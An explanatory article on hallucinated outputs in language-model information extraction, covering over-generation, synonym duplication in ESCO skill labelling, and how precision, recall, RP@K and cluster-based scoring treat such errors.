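# Hallucinated outputs in LLM-based information extraction: over-generation, synonym duplication and the precision-recall trade-off

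## Extracting lists from text with language models

Information extraction turns ordinary prose into structured data, such as a list of the skills in a job advertisement, the diagnoses in a clinical note, or the values for the fields of a form. The field predates the language models that now do much of the extraction. *Automatic Error Analysis for Document-level Information Extraction* (Das, Du and colleagues, 2022) goes back to MUC-3 and MUC-4, two evaluations held in 1991 and 1992. In MUC-4, competing systems read newswire reports of terrorist incidents in Latin America and filled in a template for each incident, with slots for the perpetrator, the target, the victims and the weapon. Those systems were largely hand-crafted. A large language model is instead trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous amount of text, and it does extraction by writing the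 answer out.

Lists that language models extract from text are often criticized for including items the text does not support and for repeating the same item under several names. Both problems have a lot to do with the model writing its answer instead of marking it in the text.

### What people extract

*Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates three classic extraction tasks with one sentence: "In 1997, Steve Jobs returned as CEO of Apple." Named-entity recognition finds the names and labels Steve Jobs a person and Apple an organization. Relation extraction links them in a triple, (Steve Jobs, Work For, Apple). Event extraction treats "returned" as the sign that someone has started in a position, then identifies the employee and the employer.

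Keyphrases are short phrases that describe what a document is about. *Zero-Shot Keyphrase Generation* (2025) distinguishes keyphrase extraction, which strictly covers only phrases that occur in the document, from keyphrase generation, which also covers "absent" ones. *Applying a Generic Sequence-to-Sequence Model for Simple and Effective Keyphrase Generation* (2022) reports that absent keyphrases make up 36% of the correct answers in the KP20K dataset and 55% in SemEval. A method that can only copy phrases from the document would therefore miss more than half of the correct answers in SemEval.

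Form filling starts from a schema, which describes the fields and what may go in each. The schemas in *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) range from 12 fields for sports results to 369 for the financial filings of US companies. What counts as correct depends on the field. An agreement number has to match exactly, a sum of money may be off by a rounding error, and "ABC Corp" is accepted for "ABC Corporation".

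The remaining form is labelling from a large fixed vocabulary, such as a set of diagnosis codes or ESCO, the European classification of skills and occupations. Often nothing in the text's wording matches the label. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) gives the example of an advertisement for someone able to publish independently in high-impact international journals. A careful reader infers English and academic writing, though the advertisement names neither. Such implied items are common. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), keyword matching missed 132 of the 457 software-engineering advertisements that called for collaboration (28.9%) and 123 of the 381 that called for communication (32.3%). For machine-learning jobs the shares were 21.7% and 27.4%. The paper counts a skill as "implicit" when the keyword patterns miss it, so some of these advertisements may name the skill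 in words that the patterns did not cover.

### Marking words and writing words

A tagger gives each word in a text a tag. In the scheme that Xu and colleagues describe, the tag marks the word as the beginning, inside or end of an item, as a single-word item, or as outside any item. In the Steve Jobs sentence, "Steve" gets the beginning tag, "Jobs" the end tag, "Apple" the single-word tag, and every other word the outside tag. A sentence of *n* words yields exactly *n* tags. The tagger may mark the wrong words or give the right words the wrong type, but every item it returns is a run of words from the text.

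A generative model has no such limit. If X is the text, P the prompt with the instructions, and Y the answer, made up of tokens y₁ to yₘ, then the probability of the answer is

p(Y | X, P) = p(y₁ | X, P) × p(y₂ | X, P, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | X, P, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

Each token depends on the text, the prompt and what the model has already written, but nothing in the formula restricts it to the words of X. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models* that knowledge from training also goes into the answer. This is how a model can infer "English" from "international journals", and also how it can add a forklift that nobody mentioned to the entry for a driver who lifts sacks, simply because the two often appear together in other advertisements. The formula has no term that separates a sound inference from a mere association, and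 both come out as likely next tokens.

The two designs fail differently in practice. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared BERT-MRC, an older model that picks out spans in the text, with LLaMA3.1-8B, a generative model that had been fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples of the task). On CoNLL2003, a standard news dataset, their overall accuracy was close, with F1 scores (explained below) of 93.04 for BERT-MRC and 93.85 for LLaMA. But omitted entities made up 45.5% of BERT-MRC's errors and only 13.7% of LLaMA's, while words that were not entities made up 11.1% of BERT-MRC's errors and 25.2% of LLaMA's. One of the latter was "Super 12", a rugby competition that the annotators had left unmarked. These percentages are shares of each model's own errors, so they show which kinds of error each model tends to make, not how often it makes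 them.

In the same experiment, however, neither model returned an entity that was absent from the sentence. Zhan and colleagues had trained LLaMA to copy the sentence with brackets around the entities, which left it little opportunity to add anything. A generative model can therefore stay as close to the text as a tagger if its output format requires it. The format matters a great deal, since average F1 on two datasets fell from 91.91 to 53.91 when they trained eight generative models to give character positions instead. The same fidelity can't be assumed in a model that has had no such training and is asked for a free-form list of skills.

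Current taggers, such as GLiNER, match stretches of text against the names of the wanted types. They typically have under a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but *Just Pass Twice* (2026) turns much larger language models into taggers of this kind, so taggers and generative models differ in their output, not necessarily in their size. Neither design is more accurate in every case. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.739 for the large version of GLiNER on clean news text, against 0.753 for a generative model with four billion parameters. On noisy text full of unfamiliar names, GLiNER scored 0.599 and the generative model 0.506. Both models are small enough to run on a personal device, so the comparison does not show how the largest generative models would do.

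### One short list with every kind of error

An invented job advertisement reads: "Van driver wanted to lift 25 kg flour sacks and take phone orders from our customers in Kraków; the office does the invoices in Excel." The task is to list the skills the driver needs, using only names from a permitted set. The set contains both "van driving" and "driving a van".

An annotator lists the four correct items: van driving, lifting heavy loads, taking orders, and Polish. This list is the answer key, and researchers often call its entries gold labels. A model returns seven items.

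| Item | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| van driving | correct | stated |
| taking orders | correct | stated |
| Polish | correct | implied by the customers in Kraków |
| driving a van | duplicate variant | a further name for an item already in the list |
| Excel | irrelevant item | in the text, but the office staff use it and not the driver |
| forklift driving | unsupported item | the text neither states nor implies it |
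| van telesales | invented label | the permitted set has no such name |
| *lifting heavy loads* | omission | stated and asked for, but missing from the list |

"Excel" and "forklift driving" are both over-generation, which means returning more distinct items than the text and the task warrant, but they need different fixes. Checking the advertisement will not catch "Excel", because the word appears there. The duplicate makes no false claim about the job, but it lengthens the list and makes any count of skills wrong. The invented label breaks any database that requires a permitted name, even if it describes something real.

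Han and colleagues divide the errors in roughly the same way, separating "unmentioned" spans, which do not occur in the input, from "unannotated" ones, which are missing from the answer key. Unmentioned spans were rare among GPT-4's mistakes, accounting for 3 of 1,948 errors in named-entity recognition and 24 of 554 in the extraction of relation triples. Unannotated spans made up 34% of the errors on relations and 48% on a task that paired product features with the reviewer's opinion of them. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the counts are mainly of historical interest, and some of the unannotated spans were probably correct items that the annotators had overlooked. The distinction is still useful, but it makes no allowance for implied items, so "Polish" would count as just as wrong as "forklift driving".

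An answer key that includes implied items depends on someone's judgment of how much a reader may infer. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti et al., 2026) reports a study in which Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini extracted triples from 30 short passages, and 280 people labelled the triples factual, deducible or wrong. The models' own labels matched those of the human majority for between 56% and 75% of the triples, depending on the model and the dataset. On passages about social situations, the models were stricter than people. For 18.3% of its triples, Mistral chose "wrong" where most people chose "deducible". People were stricter on shorter, more factual passages, where they called 14.9% of GPT-4o mini's triples wrong, compared with 1.5% on the social passages. Part of that difference may come from who was judging, since university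 students labelled the social passages and paid crowdworkers labelled the factual ones.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of returned items that are correct. Recall is the share of correct items that the model returned. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The counting rule of Das and colleagues handles most of the awkward cases. Precision is the number of matches divided by the number of items returned. Recall is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct things in the answer key, however many names each has. In one of their examples, a system returns both "electrical appliance store" and "store" as targets of an attack. Both refer to the same shop, so one counts as a match and the other as a duplicate, which lowers precision.

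The driver's list has seven items, of which three are correct, and the key has four. Precision is 3/7, or 0.43. Recall is 3/4, or 0.75. F1 comes to 0.55. (Other scoring rules treat synonyms more kindly. If "driving a van" counted as correct, precision would be 4/7.)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a system can't score well by neglecting one of them. A model that returned only "van driving" would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. Their ordinary average is 0.63, but F1 is 0.40.

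The same list also shows how filtering out hallucinations can make the results worse. Suppose a filter removes every item that has no wording behind it in the advertisement. It removes "forklift driving", as intended, but also "Polish", which is correct but only implied. Two of the five remaining items are correct, so precision falls to 0.40, recall to 0.50, and F1 from 0.55 to 0.44. With more unsupported items and fewer implied ones, the filter would have improved the list, so it is hard to judge a filter without knowing the mix of items it will be applied to.

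### Contradicting the source and going beyond it

Researchers usually divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates both with summaries. A summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, when the source gives 2019, contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source does not mention, contains an extrinsic one. Hallucinations in lists are mostly extrinsic, since a bare item like "forklift driving" contradicts nothing in the advertisement. Intrinsic ones are more common in records, where a field can hold the wrong date. Ferguson and colleagues class a wrong value as an accuracy error and reserve "hallucination" for a value that is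 absent from the source.

A statement that can't be confirmed from the source text may well be true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) describe a model that correctly added the year 2016 to a summary about the London mayoral election, although the article did not give the year. They argue that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is factual, though over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were wrong. They also hold that paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document are not hallucinations, which is why "Polish" counts as correct.

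*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which includes agreement with the text supplied. An extracted list describes a document, so it should be judged by its faithfulness. Suppose an advertisement for a van driver mentions handling flour sacks but not driving a forklift. Adding forklift driving to the extracted skills is an error, even if most such drivers can do it. A job-matching service that uses this list will turn away applicants who can't drive a forklift but meet every requirement in the advertisement. An economist who counts forklift skills across a million such records will partly be counting skills that the model added.

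## How re-ranking adds skills a job advertisement does not mention

Counting skills across a million job advertisements requires a common set of skill names. In Europe the usual choice is ESCO, which the European Commission developed. It lists close to 14,000 skills, each with a preferred name and a short description, and over 3,000 occupations. Many of the skills overlap. Decorte, Van Hautte and colleagues point out in *Efficient Text Encoders for Labor Market Analysis* (2025) that "machine learning" and "utilise machine learning" are separate entries.

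Giving a language model all of ESCO for every sentence of every advertisement would be slow and expensive, so many systems first use a cheaper search to find a few dozen candidate labels, then have a language model choose among them and rank them. This last step, called re-ranking, usually improves results on standard tests, but the final list can still contain skills that have little to do with the advertisement. For example, a system called Infer-Retrieve-Rank extracted skills including "collaborate on international energy projects" from the question "Are you ready to work in a dynamic and international team?"

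Decorte and colleagues attribute the skills that an advertisement does not mention to GPT-4, which re-ranks the labels in the system. Their examples show that the system returns too many labels, but it is harder to attribute the excess to GPT-4, because it was instructed to give ten labels and because re-ranking seems to remove more wrong labels than it adds.

### From a sentence to ESCO labels

D'Oosterlinck, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning for Extreme Multi-Label Classification*, built Infer-Retrieve-Rank from three existing models without training them further. In the Infer step, Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model, takes a sentence from an advertisement and lists the skills it finds. The ESCO list is too long to fit in the prompt, so the model generates skill names without seeing the official ones.

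The Retrieve step matches these guesses to real ESCO labels. An embedding model converts every guess and every label into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The program then sorts all the labels by their cosine similarity to the nearest guess. In the Rank step, GPT-4 receives the sentence and the top labels and picks the best ones in order.

Extra labels can enter at every step. Llama's prompt ends with "Always return skills", which makes no allowance for a sentence that contains none. The retriever sorts the whole of ESCO and has no minimum similarity, so it returns real labels for a bad guess as well as a good one. If Llama wrote "international collaboration" for the sentence about the team, GPT-4 would receive the nearest labels even if none of them fitted.

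GPT-4 is instructed to pick "the 10 most applicable skills" from the options, and to pick skills "directly expressed in the snippet". It can rarely do both, because half of the sentences in the three test sets have at most one label in the answer key, and about 95% have four or fewer. GPT-4 can either return fewer than ten labels or fill the list with skills that the sentence does not express. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used almost the same wording for the medical task of extracting adverse drug reactions from research papers. Ten is a more reasonable number there, because the median paper has three labels and some have 14 or more.

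### Nine wrong labels at no cost

The standard score for this task does nothing to discourage a long list. It is called rank-precision at K, and it covers only the first K labels that a system returns:

RP@K = (1/N) × Σₙ [ (1 / min(K, Rₙ)) × Σₖ Rel(n, k) ], with k running from 1 to K.

N is the number of sentences and Rₙ is the number of labels in the answer key for sentence n. Rel(n, k) is 1 if the label in position k is in the key, and 0 otherwise.

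If a sentence has one correct label and K is 10, the smaller of K and the number of correct labels is 1, so the sentence scores 1 if the correct label is anywhere in the first ten places and 0 if it is not. A system that returns only the correct label scores 1, and so does a system that returns nine wrong labels before the correct one, although the second system's precision is 0.10 and its F1 is 0.18.

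The same holds whenever the key has at most K labels. RP@K is then the recall of the first K labels, despite the word "precision" in its name. The van driver's list in the previous section would score 0.75 at K = 10, the same as its recall. Adding three wrong items would lower its precision from 0.43 to 0.30 but leave the score at 0.75. Filling the empty places with guesses can therefore raise a system's score but never lower it.

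Listing duplicates can even raise a system's score. According to Decorte and colleagues, the annotators of these test sets recorded one representative ESCO label for each skill, even where several would have been correct. Suppose they chose "understand spoken English" for a sentence about speaking English. A system that returned only "English" would score 0, while one that listed every variant would score 1. A system also gets no credit for returning nothing when a sentence contains no skills, because Rₙ would be 0 and the formula would divide by zero.

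Clavié and Soulié (2023), in *Large Language Models as Batteries-Included Zero-Shot ESCO Skills Matchers*, used the same measure on two of the same test sets and gave a reason for its leniency. They argue that because so many skills overlap, the key probably lacks many relevant labels, either through oversight or because the annotator had to choose among similar ones. They therefore wanted to find the labels in the key "without harsh penalties for additional labels". This is sensible for comparing search methods, but less so for deciding what goes into a database, where someone will read the nine extra labels as requirements of the job.

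D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tuned their system on RP@10. For each step that uses a language model, a "teacher" model produced sample answers for ten unlabelled sentences. A program called DSPy then built ten candidate prompts from different samples and kept the one that scored best on about 50 labelled sentences. In this search, a sample answer with ten labels can never do worse than the same answer cut down to its one correct label.

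It is unclear how much the tuning added to the problem. Tuning made the largest difference to Llama's guesses, raising RP@10 on the HOUSE test set from 30.69% to 52.62% before any re-ranking. The paper does not report whether the tuned prompt led to better guesses or just to more of them. Tuning GPT-4's prompt lowered RP@10 by less than a percentage point on HOUSE and TECH and raised it by about three points on TECHWOLF. RP@5 rose on all three, by between 2.8 and 5.7 points. This suggests that the tuning mainly moved correct labels higher up the list, and the instruction to pick ten was already in the prompt before tuning.

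### The comparison on 136 sentences

Decorte and colleagues compared the outputs of Infer-Retrieve-Rank and their own system, ConTeXT-match, which has 109 million parameters and generates no text. ConTeXT-match compares each ESCO label with every word of the sentence, gives the most weight to the words closest in meaning to the label, and combines the similarities into one score. It then discards labels that score below a cutoff and filters out near-duplicates. Infer-Retrieve-Rank has no such cutoff, so Decorte and colleagues kept its top five labels for every sentence, which they considered realistic for practical use.

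They ran both systems on 136 sentences and read the results. Three of their examples show the main differences.

| Sentence | ConTeXT-match | Infer-Retrieve-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| "Work on a mix of front-end, back-end and cloud technologies." | cloud technologies | cloud technologies; cloud security and compliance; design cloud architecture; manage cloud data and storage; implement front-end website design |
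| "Fluent in written and spoken English" | English | English; understand spoken English; understand written English; write English; communication |
| "Are you ready to work in a dynamic and international team?" | work in an international environment | develop international cooperation strategies; collaborate on international energy projects (two of its labels) |

Three of the five labels for the sentence about cloud technologies are unsupported, because working with these technologies does not imply designing the architecture or handling compliance. The extra labels for English, by contrast, are mostly duplicate variants. The labels for the international team are the worst, since nothing in that sentence suggests the energy industry or the writing of strategies.

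ConTeXT-match's short list is also flawed, because it leaves out front-end and back-end work, which the first sentence names. If the answer key had one label for each of the three areas, ConTeXT-match would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.33. Infer-Retrieve-Rank would have a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.67, counting the website label as front-end work. Both would have an F1 of 0.50. On these lists as they stand, RP@5 would be 0.33 for ConTeXT-match and 0.67 for Infer-Retrieve-Rank. The noisier list would therefore score lower on precision, the same on F1, and twice as high on recall and RP@5.

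ConTeXT-match also hallucinated occasionally. Given "HTML and CSS (LESS, SCSS, PostCSS)", it returned JSSS, a different technology, where Infer-Retrieve-Rank correctly returned LESS and SCSS. Decorte and colleagues, who built ConTeXT-match, still conclude that it "fails mainly by omission or minor token glitches", and Infer-Retrieve-Rank by "over-generation and synonym duplication". They recommend Infer-Retrieve-Rank only where recall matters most and someone can merge the duplicates and check the results by hand. Running it on the 136 sentences cost $4.06, including $3.06 for GPT-4, while running ConTeXT-match cost about a twentieth of a cent.

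The comparison shows what goes wrong but gives no counts, so a reader can't tell whether the energy projects label is typical or the strangest in the set. The four people who picked the examples had also built one of the two systems, although two of them, Chris Develder and Thomas Demeester, also co-wrote the Infer-Retrieve-Rank paper. The four ran Infer-Retrieve-Rank with a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, while the original paper describes the 7-billion one. The 136 sentences are the validation sets of HOUSE and TECH, which both teams had already used to develop their systems, so neither system was tested on new material.

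### How much of this is GPT-4's doing

The two systems have similar ranking scores. The table gives the published results on the three test sets, along with the results of Infer-Retrieve-Rank without the GPT-4 step.

| System | HOUSE RP@5 | HOUSE RP@10 | TECH RP@5 | TECH RP@10 | TECHWOLF RP@5 | TECHWOLF RP@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without GPT-4 | 42.47 | 52.62 | 55.01 | 62.45 | 47.49 | 56.50 |
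| Infer-Retrieve-Rank | 56.50 | 65.76 | 59.61 | 70.23 | 57.04 | 65.17 |
| ConTeXT-match | 51.09 | 65.84 | 63.98 | 73.99 | 57.69 | 66.08 |

Three of the six gaps between ConTeXT-match and the full Infer-Retrieve-Rank are smaller than one point, and the largest is 5.4 points, in favour of Infer-Retrieve-Rank. (Decorte and colleagues list its RP@10 on HOUSE as 66.51, but that score belongs to the version with an untuned GPT-4 prompt.) The ConTeXT-match scores come from its full ranking, without the cutoff. When both systems must return five labels, they find about the same number of correct ones and therefore about the same number of wrong ones. The difference in the 136-sentence comparison is thus more likely to have arisen because one system could stop after a single label and the other could not than because one is more accurate overall.

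When a system always returns five labels and a sentence has only one correct label, at least four of the five must be wrong or redundant, whatever model chose them. For 100 HOUSE sentences with one correct label each, the system would return 500 labels. At the published RP@5, about 458 of them would be wrong without GPT-4. Adding GPT-4 would replace 14 of those with correct labels, but even a perfect re-ranker would still return 400 wrong or redundant ones.

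By this calculation, GPT-4 reduces the number of wrong labels, but it could still change what kind they are. Decorte and colleagues describe its additions as "hallucinated abstractions", and GPT-4 may be replacing ordinary mistakes with more far-fetched ones. The ranking scores can't show whether this happens, because they treat all wrong labels alike.

The examples suggest that the retriever is at least partly responsible. All three unsupported cloud labels contain the word "cloud", and both labels for the international team contain "international". Matching on a shared word is a typical fault of similarity search. GPT-4 could choose only from the options it received, so the energy projects label must already have been among them. GPT-4 also erred by failing to reject that label, which its instructions excluded. To separate the two causes, someone would have to compare the retriever's top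 five with GPT-4's top five for the same sentences, then repeat the test with a prompt that allows a shorter list. Neither paper does this.

Unlike "van telesales" in the earlier example, which no vocabulary contained, these unsupported labels are real ESCO skills. A program that checks every label against ESCO would accept "collaborate on international energy projects", even though the advertisement does not mention it.

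Other re-rankers do invent labels. Clavié and Soulié found that GPT-3.5 frequently made up skills that echoed the wording of the advertisement and ranked them above the real candidates, despite repeated instructions to use only the list. With an ordinary prompt and all the candidates, its RP@10 on HOUSE was 38.68, compared with 46.47 for their best search method without re-ranking. When they had the model write its answer as a Python function that returns the ranked list, the invented labels almost disappeared and the score rose to 51.44. The same change raised GPT-4's score on HOUSE only from 60.09 to 61.02.

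### The NO_LABEL option

Clavié and Soulié tell the model in their prompt that possibly none of the candidates match, and that it should answer NO_LABEL in that case. The prompt for Infer-Retrieve-Rank lacks this option to return nothing.

The NO_LABEL option does not help with the more common case of a sentence that has one or two skills. The prompt does not allow a model that uses NO_LABEL to assign any other label, and it ends with a request for "your 10 most likely labels". A model that follows the prompt exactly has to return either ten skills or none. In the body of the paper, Clavié and Soulié instead describe NO_LABEL as a way to fill the remaining places when fewer than ten candidates match. That would have solved the problem, but it contradicts the prompt they printed.

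They also did not test the NO_LABEL option on its own, though they report scores with and without re-ranking and with and without the Python format. The test sets would not have shown much benefit anyway, because their extracts contain skills and RP@K has no penalty for padding. The experiment therefore does not show whether such an option reduces unsupported skills.

### Counting the wrong skills

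The largest recent count comes from the 2026 WorkRB Challenge, a competition where participants ranked all of ESCO for each sentence. In *Grading the Unannotated*, Veys, Gasco and Decorte (2026) used a language model to grade 4.3 million text-skill pairs from 0 to 4. Grade 0 means the skill belongs to a different line of work. Grade 1 means it fits the occupation, but the sentence neither mentions nor directly implies the activity. Grades 2 to 4 are for skills with a basis in the text, ranging from overly general ones to those equivalent to a human annotator's choice.

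Veys and colleagues then counted the grade-0 skills among each system's first 100 results. Plain keyword search returned 79, the two trained baselines (one of them ConTeXT-match) between 34 and 37, the median entry 17 and the winner 9. The winner's first ten results contained an average of only 0.15 such skills per sentence. Nearly all the top entries used re-ranking, and the researchers conclude that it helped by removing nonsense rather than by finding more correct skills. Jens-Joris Decorte, who led the work on ConTeXT-match, co-wrote the paper, so its finding does not promote his own system.

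This is good evidence that re-ranking does not in itself fill lists with irrelevant skills, but re-ranking with GPT-4 may still do so. The winner's re-rankers were fine-tuned models that read a sentence and a label together and return a score, with no instruction to pick ten skills. An entry that had Claude re-rank the top 200 candidates without any training still came eleventh, scoring 0.81 against 0.61 for ConTeXT-match. Results also depend on which candidates the re-ranker receives. One participant applied a 35-billion-parameter re-ranker to keyword search results and scored only 0.29.

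The count also leaves out the kind of error that Decorte and colleagues complained about. "Design cloud architecture" is related to the work of someone who uses cloud technologies, so it would probably get grade 1 and not appear among the 9 or the 34, even though it is unsupported. On the four test sets made of job-advertisement sentences, an average of about 21 skills per sentence have grade 2 or higher, and the ideal list of 100 has almost none with grade 0, so nearly 80 of its skills would have grade 1. The challenge gives partial credit for these, which makes sense for ranking suggestions but would be badly wrong for recording what an employer asked for.

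The language model's grades are fairly reliable at the bottom of the scale. A human expert who graded a sample without seeing the model's answers agreed with 85% of its zeros. Across all grades, the model's grade was higher than the expert's in 29% of cases and lower in 12%. Veys and colleagues warn that the best entries also relied on language models, so some of their advantage may come from assessing relevance in the same way as the grading model.

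Without re-ranking, a language model can produce far more errors than this section has described so far. In *Job Skill Extraction via LLM-Centric Multi-Module Framework*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B mark the skills in sentences from advertisements, with similar examples and ESCO definitions in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, its precision on the SkillSpan dataset was 0.123, or about seven wrong skills for every correct one, and its recall was 0.338. Fine-tuning raised precision to 0.508 and recall to 0.571, so precision improved without a loss of recall. However, their strict scoring counts a skill with one extra word as wrong, and they give no separate figure for skills that the model made up.

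In Sun (2026), *Contrastive Bi-Encoder Models for Multi-Label Skill Extraction*, a filter was meant to pass on only sentences that contain skills. It wrongly let through 58 of 1,000 sentences from Chinese advertisements and wrongly dropped 67. The next step can then find skills in sentences that contain none.

*Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) estimates how many correct and wrong skills its system, SkillMatch, returns at full scale, on 5.34 million sentences from 234,000 advertisements. SkillMatch first filters the sentences, then matches them to ESCO skills and keeps only matches that score above 0.87. It returned about 1.2 million correct skills and 195,000 wrong ones, a precision of 0.86. Without the filter and the cutoff, it would have returned 3.2 million correct skills and 2.1 million wrong ones, a precision of 0.60. The filter and cutoff therefore removed about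 1.9 million wrong skills and 2 million correct ones.

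## Scoring a list when items have synonyms and answer keys have gaps

The number of skills counted as wrong depends on the scoring rule. If an annotator recorded "English" for a sentence and a system returns "write English", one rule counts this as a false positive (a returned item scored as an error), another counts it as correct, and another gives it partial credit. Two systems that invent skills equally often can therefore have very different published precision figures.

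### Matching by wording and by meaning

The simplest rule is exact matching, which accepts an item only if the answer key contains the same words. Most scorers first reduce words to their stems, so that "neural networks" matches "neural network". Wu, Yin and Chang (2023), in *KPEval*, reviewed 76 papers on keyphrases and found that 75 used exact matching and 51 used nothing else. Exact matching takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it penalizes a synonym the annotator did not think of as much as an invented term.

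Giving credit for shared words creates a different problem, because a wrong answer can score as well as a correct one. *BenchIE* (Gashteovski, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from CaRB, a benchmark for open information extraction, where systems turn sentences into triples without a fixed list of relations. In the sentence, a senator is confident of having "sufficient votes to block such a measure with procedural actions". A triple that gives him "sufficient actions" is wrong, but all its words occur in the matching slots of the reference triple. It gets a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.50, the same as the correct triple, which gives him "sufficient votes".

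Wu and colleagues compare meanings instead. They convert every phrase into an embedding and use cosine similarity, as the retriever in Infer-Retrieve-Rank does. For returned phrases p₁ to pₘ and key phrases y₁ to yₙ, their semantic precision and recall are

SemP = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(pᵢ, yⱼ)

SemR = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ sim(pᵢ, yⱼ).

Each returned phrase gets the similarity of its closest match in the key, and SemP is the average. SemR is the average similarity of each key phrase to its closest returned phrase. Wu and colleagues had crowdworkers rate how close each phrase came to its best match, then compared the rankings given by the scores and the ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings. On KP20k, tau was 0.59 for exact matching and 0.74 for semantic matching. On KPTimes, a news dataset, it was 0.68 and 0.79. The gain depends on the embedding model, since one called SpanBERT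 did worse than exact matching on both datasets.

Semantic matching can also give too much credit to items that are close but wrong. Wu and colleagues give the example of "hard problem", which may score well against "NP-hard problem" although it means something else. In a list of skills, "design cloud architecture" would similarly get a lot of credit for being close to "cloud technologies".

Duplicates also score well, because each returned phrase is scored against its own best match. Five names for the same thing can each score close to 1. Wu and colleagues therefore measure repetition separately, by the share of repeated words and by the average similarity between the items in a list. GPT-3.5, given five examples, had the lowest share of repeated words of the systems they tested. This is somewhat reassuring about language models, although GPT-3.5 is old and the measure can't detect synonyms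 that share no words. Both repetition measures also ignore the source text, so adding a few unrelated invented items would make a list look less repetitive.

### Clusters of equivalent labels

Another approach is to list all the acceptable names in advance and group the synonyms. Gashteovski and colleagues did this for 300 English sentences, grouping triples that express the same fact into "fact synsets". A system's triple has to match one of these triples exactly. Two experts each spent 80 hours on the English sentences and produced 136,357 triples in 1,350 synsets. Most of the variants differ only in small words such as "a" or "such", which is why the Chinese version of the benchmark has only 5,318 triples for 994 synsets.

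A synset counts as one correct answer however many of its triples the system returns, so extra names for a fact already found do not change the score. Triples that match no synset are false positives, and synsets that the system misses are omissions.

Decorte and colleagues brought clusters to skill extraction with a benchmark called Skill-XL. The older test sets record a single representative ESCO label for each skill. In Skill-XL, annotators were asked to record every label that applies to a sentence and to group the equally informative ones. Twelve experts in artificial intelligence annotated 111 complete job advertisements, posted in the United States in January 2024, spending about half an hour on each advertisement. Half of the advertisements in each expert's main set came from a random sample and half from a sample chosen for variety.

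The result is 8,471 labels in 3,674 clusters, or about 76 labels and 33 clusters per advertisement. An average advertisement has 49 sentences, of which a segmentation program marked only 23 as relevant.

In one sentence, the required knowledge is "Machine Learning and Data Science algorithms". Its first cluster contains "machine learning", "utilise machine learning" and "ML (computer programming)", and its second contains "algorithms" and "data analytics". The first two labels are plainly duplicates. The third is probably a mistake, because ESCO uses this form for programming languages, as in "Python (computer programming)", and ML is also the name of a language. "Algorithms" and "data analytics" are hardly synonyms. The clusters therefore group labels that an annotator found interchangeable in that sentence, which is a looser standard than synonymy.

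Skill-XL has three measures:

- Precision is the share of returned labels that belong to any cluster in the key.
- Recall is the share of clusters from which the system returned at least one label.
- Redundancy is the largest share of the correct labels that could be dropped without losing a cluster.

Precision counts labels and recall counts clusters, so a second label from a cluster the system has already found counts as correct and can raise precision, but it can't raise recall.

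Suppose the answer key has three clusters, A, B and C. A system returns six labels. Three belong to A, one belongs to B and two are unsupported. The table shows three ways to score this list.

| Scoring | Correct labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted label per cluster | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skill-XL clusters | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Skill-XL clusters, after merging duplicates | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

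The first row assumes that the system returned the accepted labels for both A and B. If the accepted label for A were a fourth label that the system did not return, precision would be 0.17 and recall 0.33. Redundancy before merging is 50%, because two of the four correct labels could be removed.

Merging the duplicates removes no skill from the list, but it lowers Skill-XL precision from 0.67 to 0.50 and F1 from 0.67 to 0.57. This is because the two unsupported labels make up a larger share of the shorter list. Someone comparing two systems on Skill-XL should therefore look at redundancy as well as F1. The rule for fact synsets gives a precision of 2/4 without merging, because it counts two facts found and two false positives.

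Das and colleagues do the opposite and count every duplicate as an error. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (2026) applies the same rule to relation triples, and also counts invented relation labels and entities that match nothing in the key as errors. Dropping such items before scoring would hide these errors. A system that returns 16 correct triples and 20 junk ones has a precision of 0.44, but dropping the junk would raise it to 1.

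### When annotators disagree

Skill-XL includes some advertisements that two or more experts annotated independently. Decorte and colleagues scored each expert's labels as a system's output, with another expert's labels as the key, and the average F1 was 0.44. Their model, ConTeXT-match, scored 0.41 with 17% redundancy on the randomly sampled test advertisements, and 0.40 with 15% redundancy on the varied ones.

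If precision and recall are about equal, an expert who scores 0.44 would have more than half of their labels marked as false positives, even though they read the advertisement and chose each label deliberately. Many of the model's false positives may likewise be labels that a different annotator would have accepted. A precision of about 0.4 on Skill-XL is therefore weak evidence that the other 60% of the labels are hallucinations.

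The model's F1 is not enough to conclude that it is nearly as good as an expert, because the same F1 can come from different kinds of error. Experts probably disagree mostly about reasonable labels, whereas a model may also return absurd ones. Decorte and colleagues also chose the cutoff with the highest F1 on separate advertisements, which gave the model an advantage that the annotators did not have. Decorte and colleagues call the agreement high for so many labels, and choosing about 76 labels from nearly 14,000 does leave a lot of room for disagreement.

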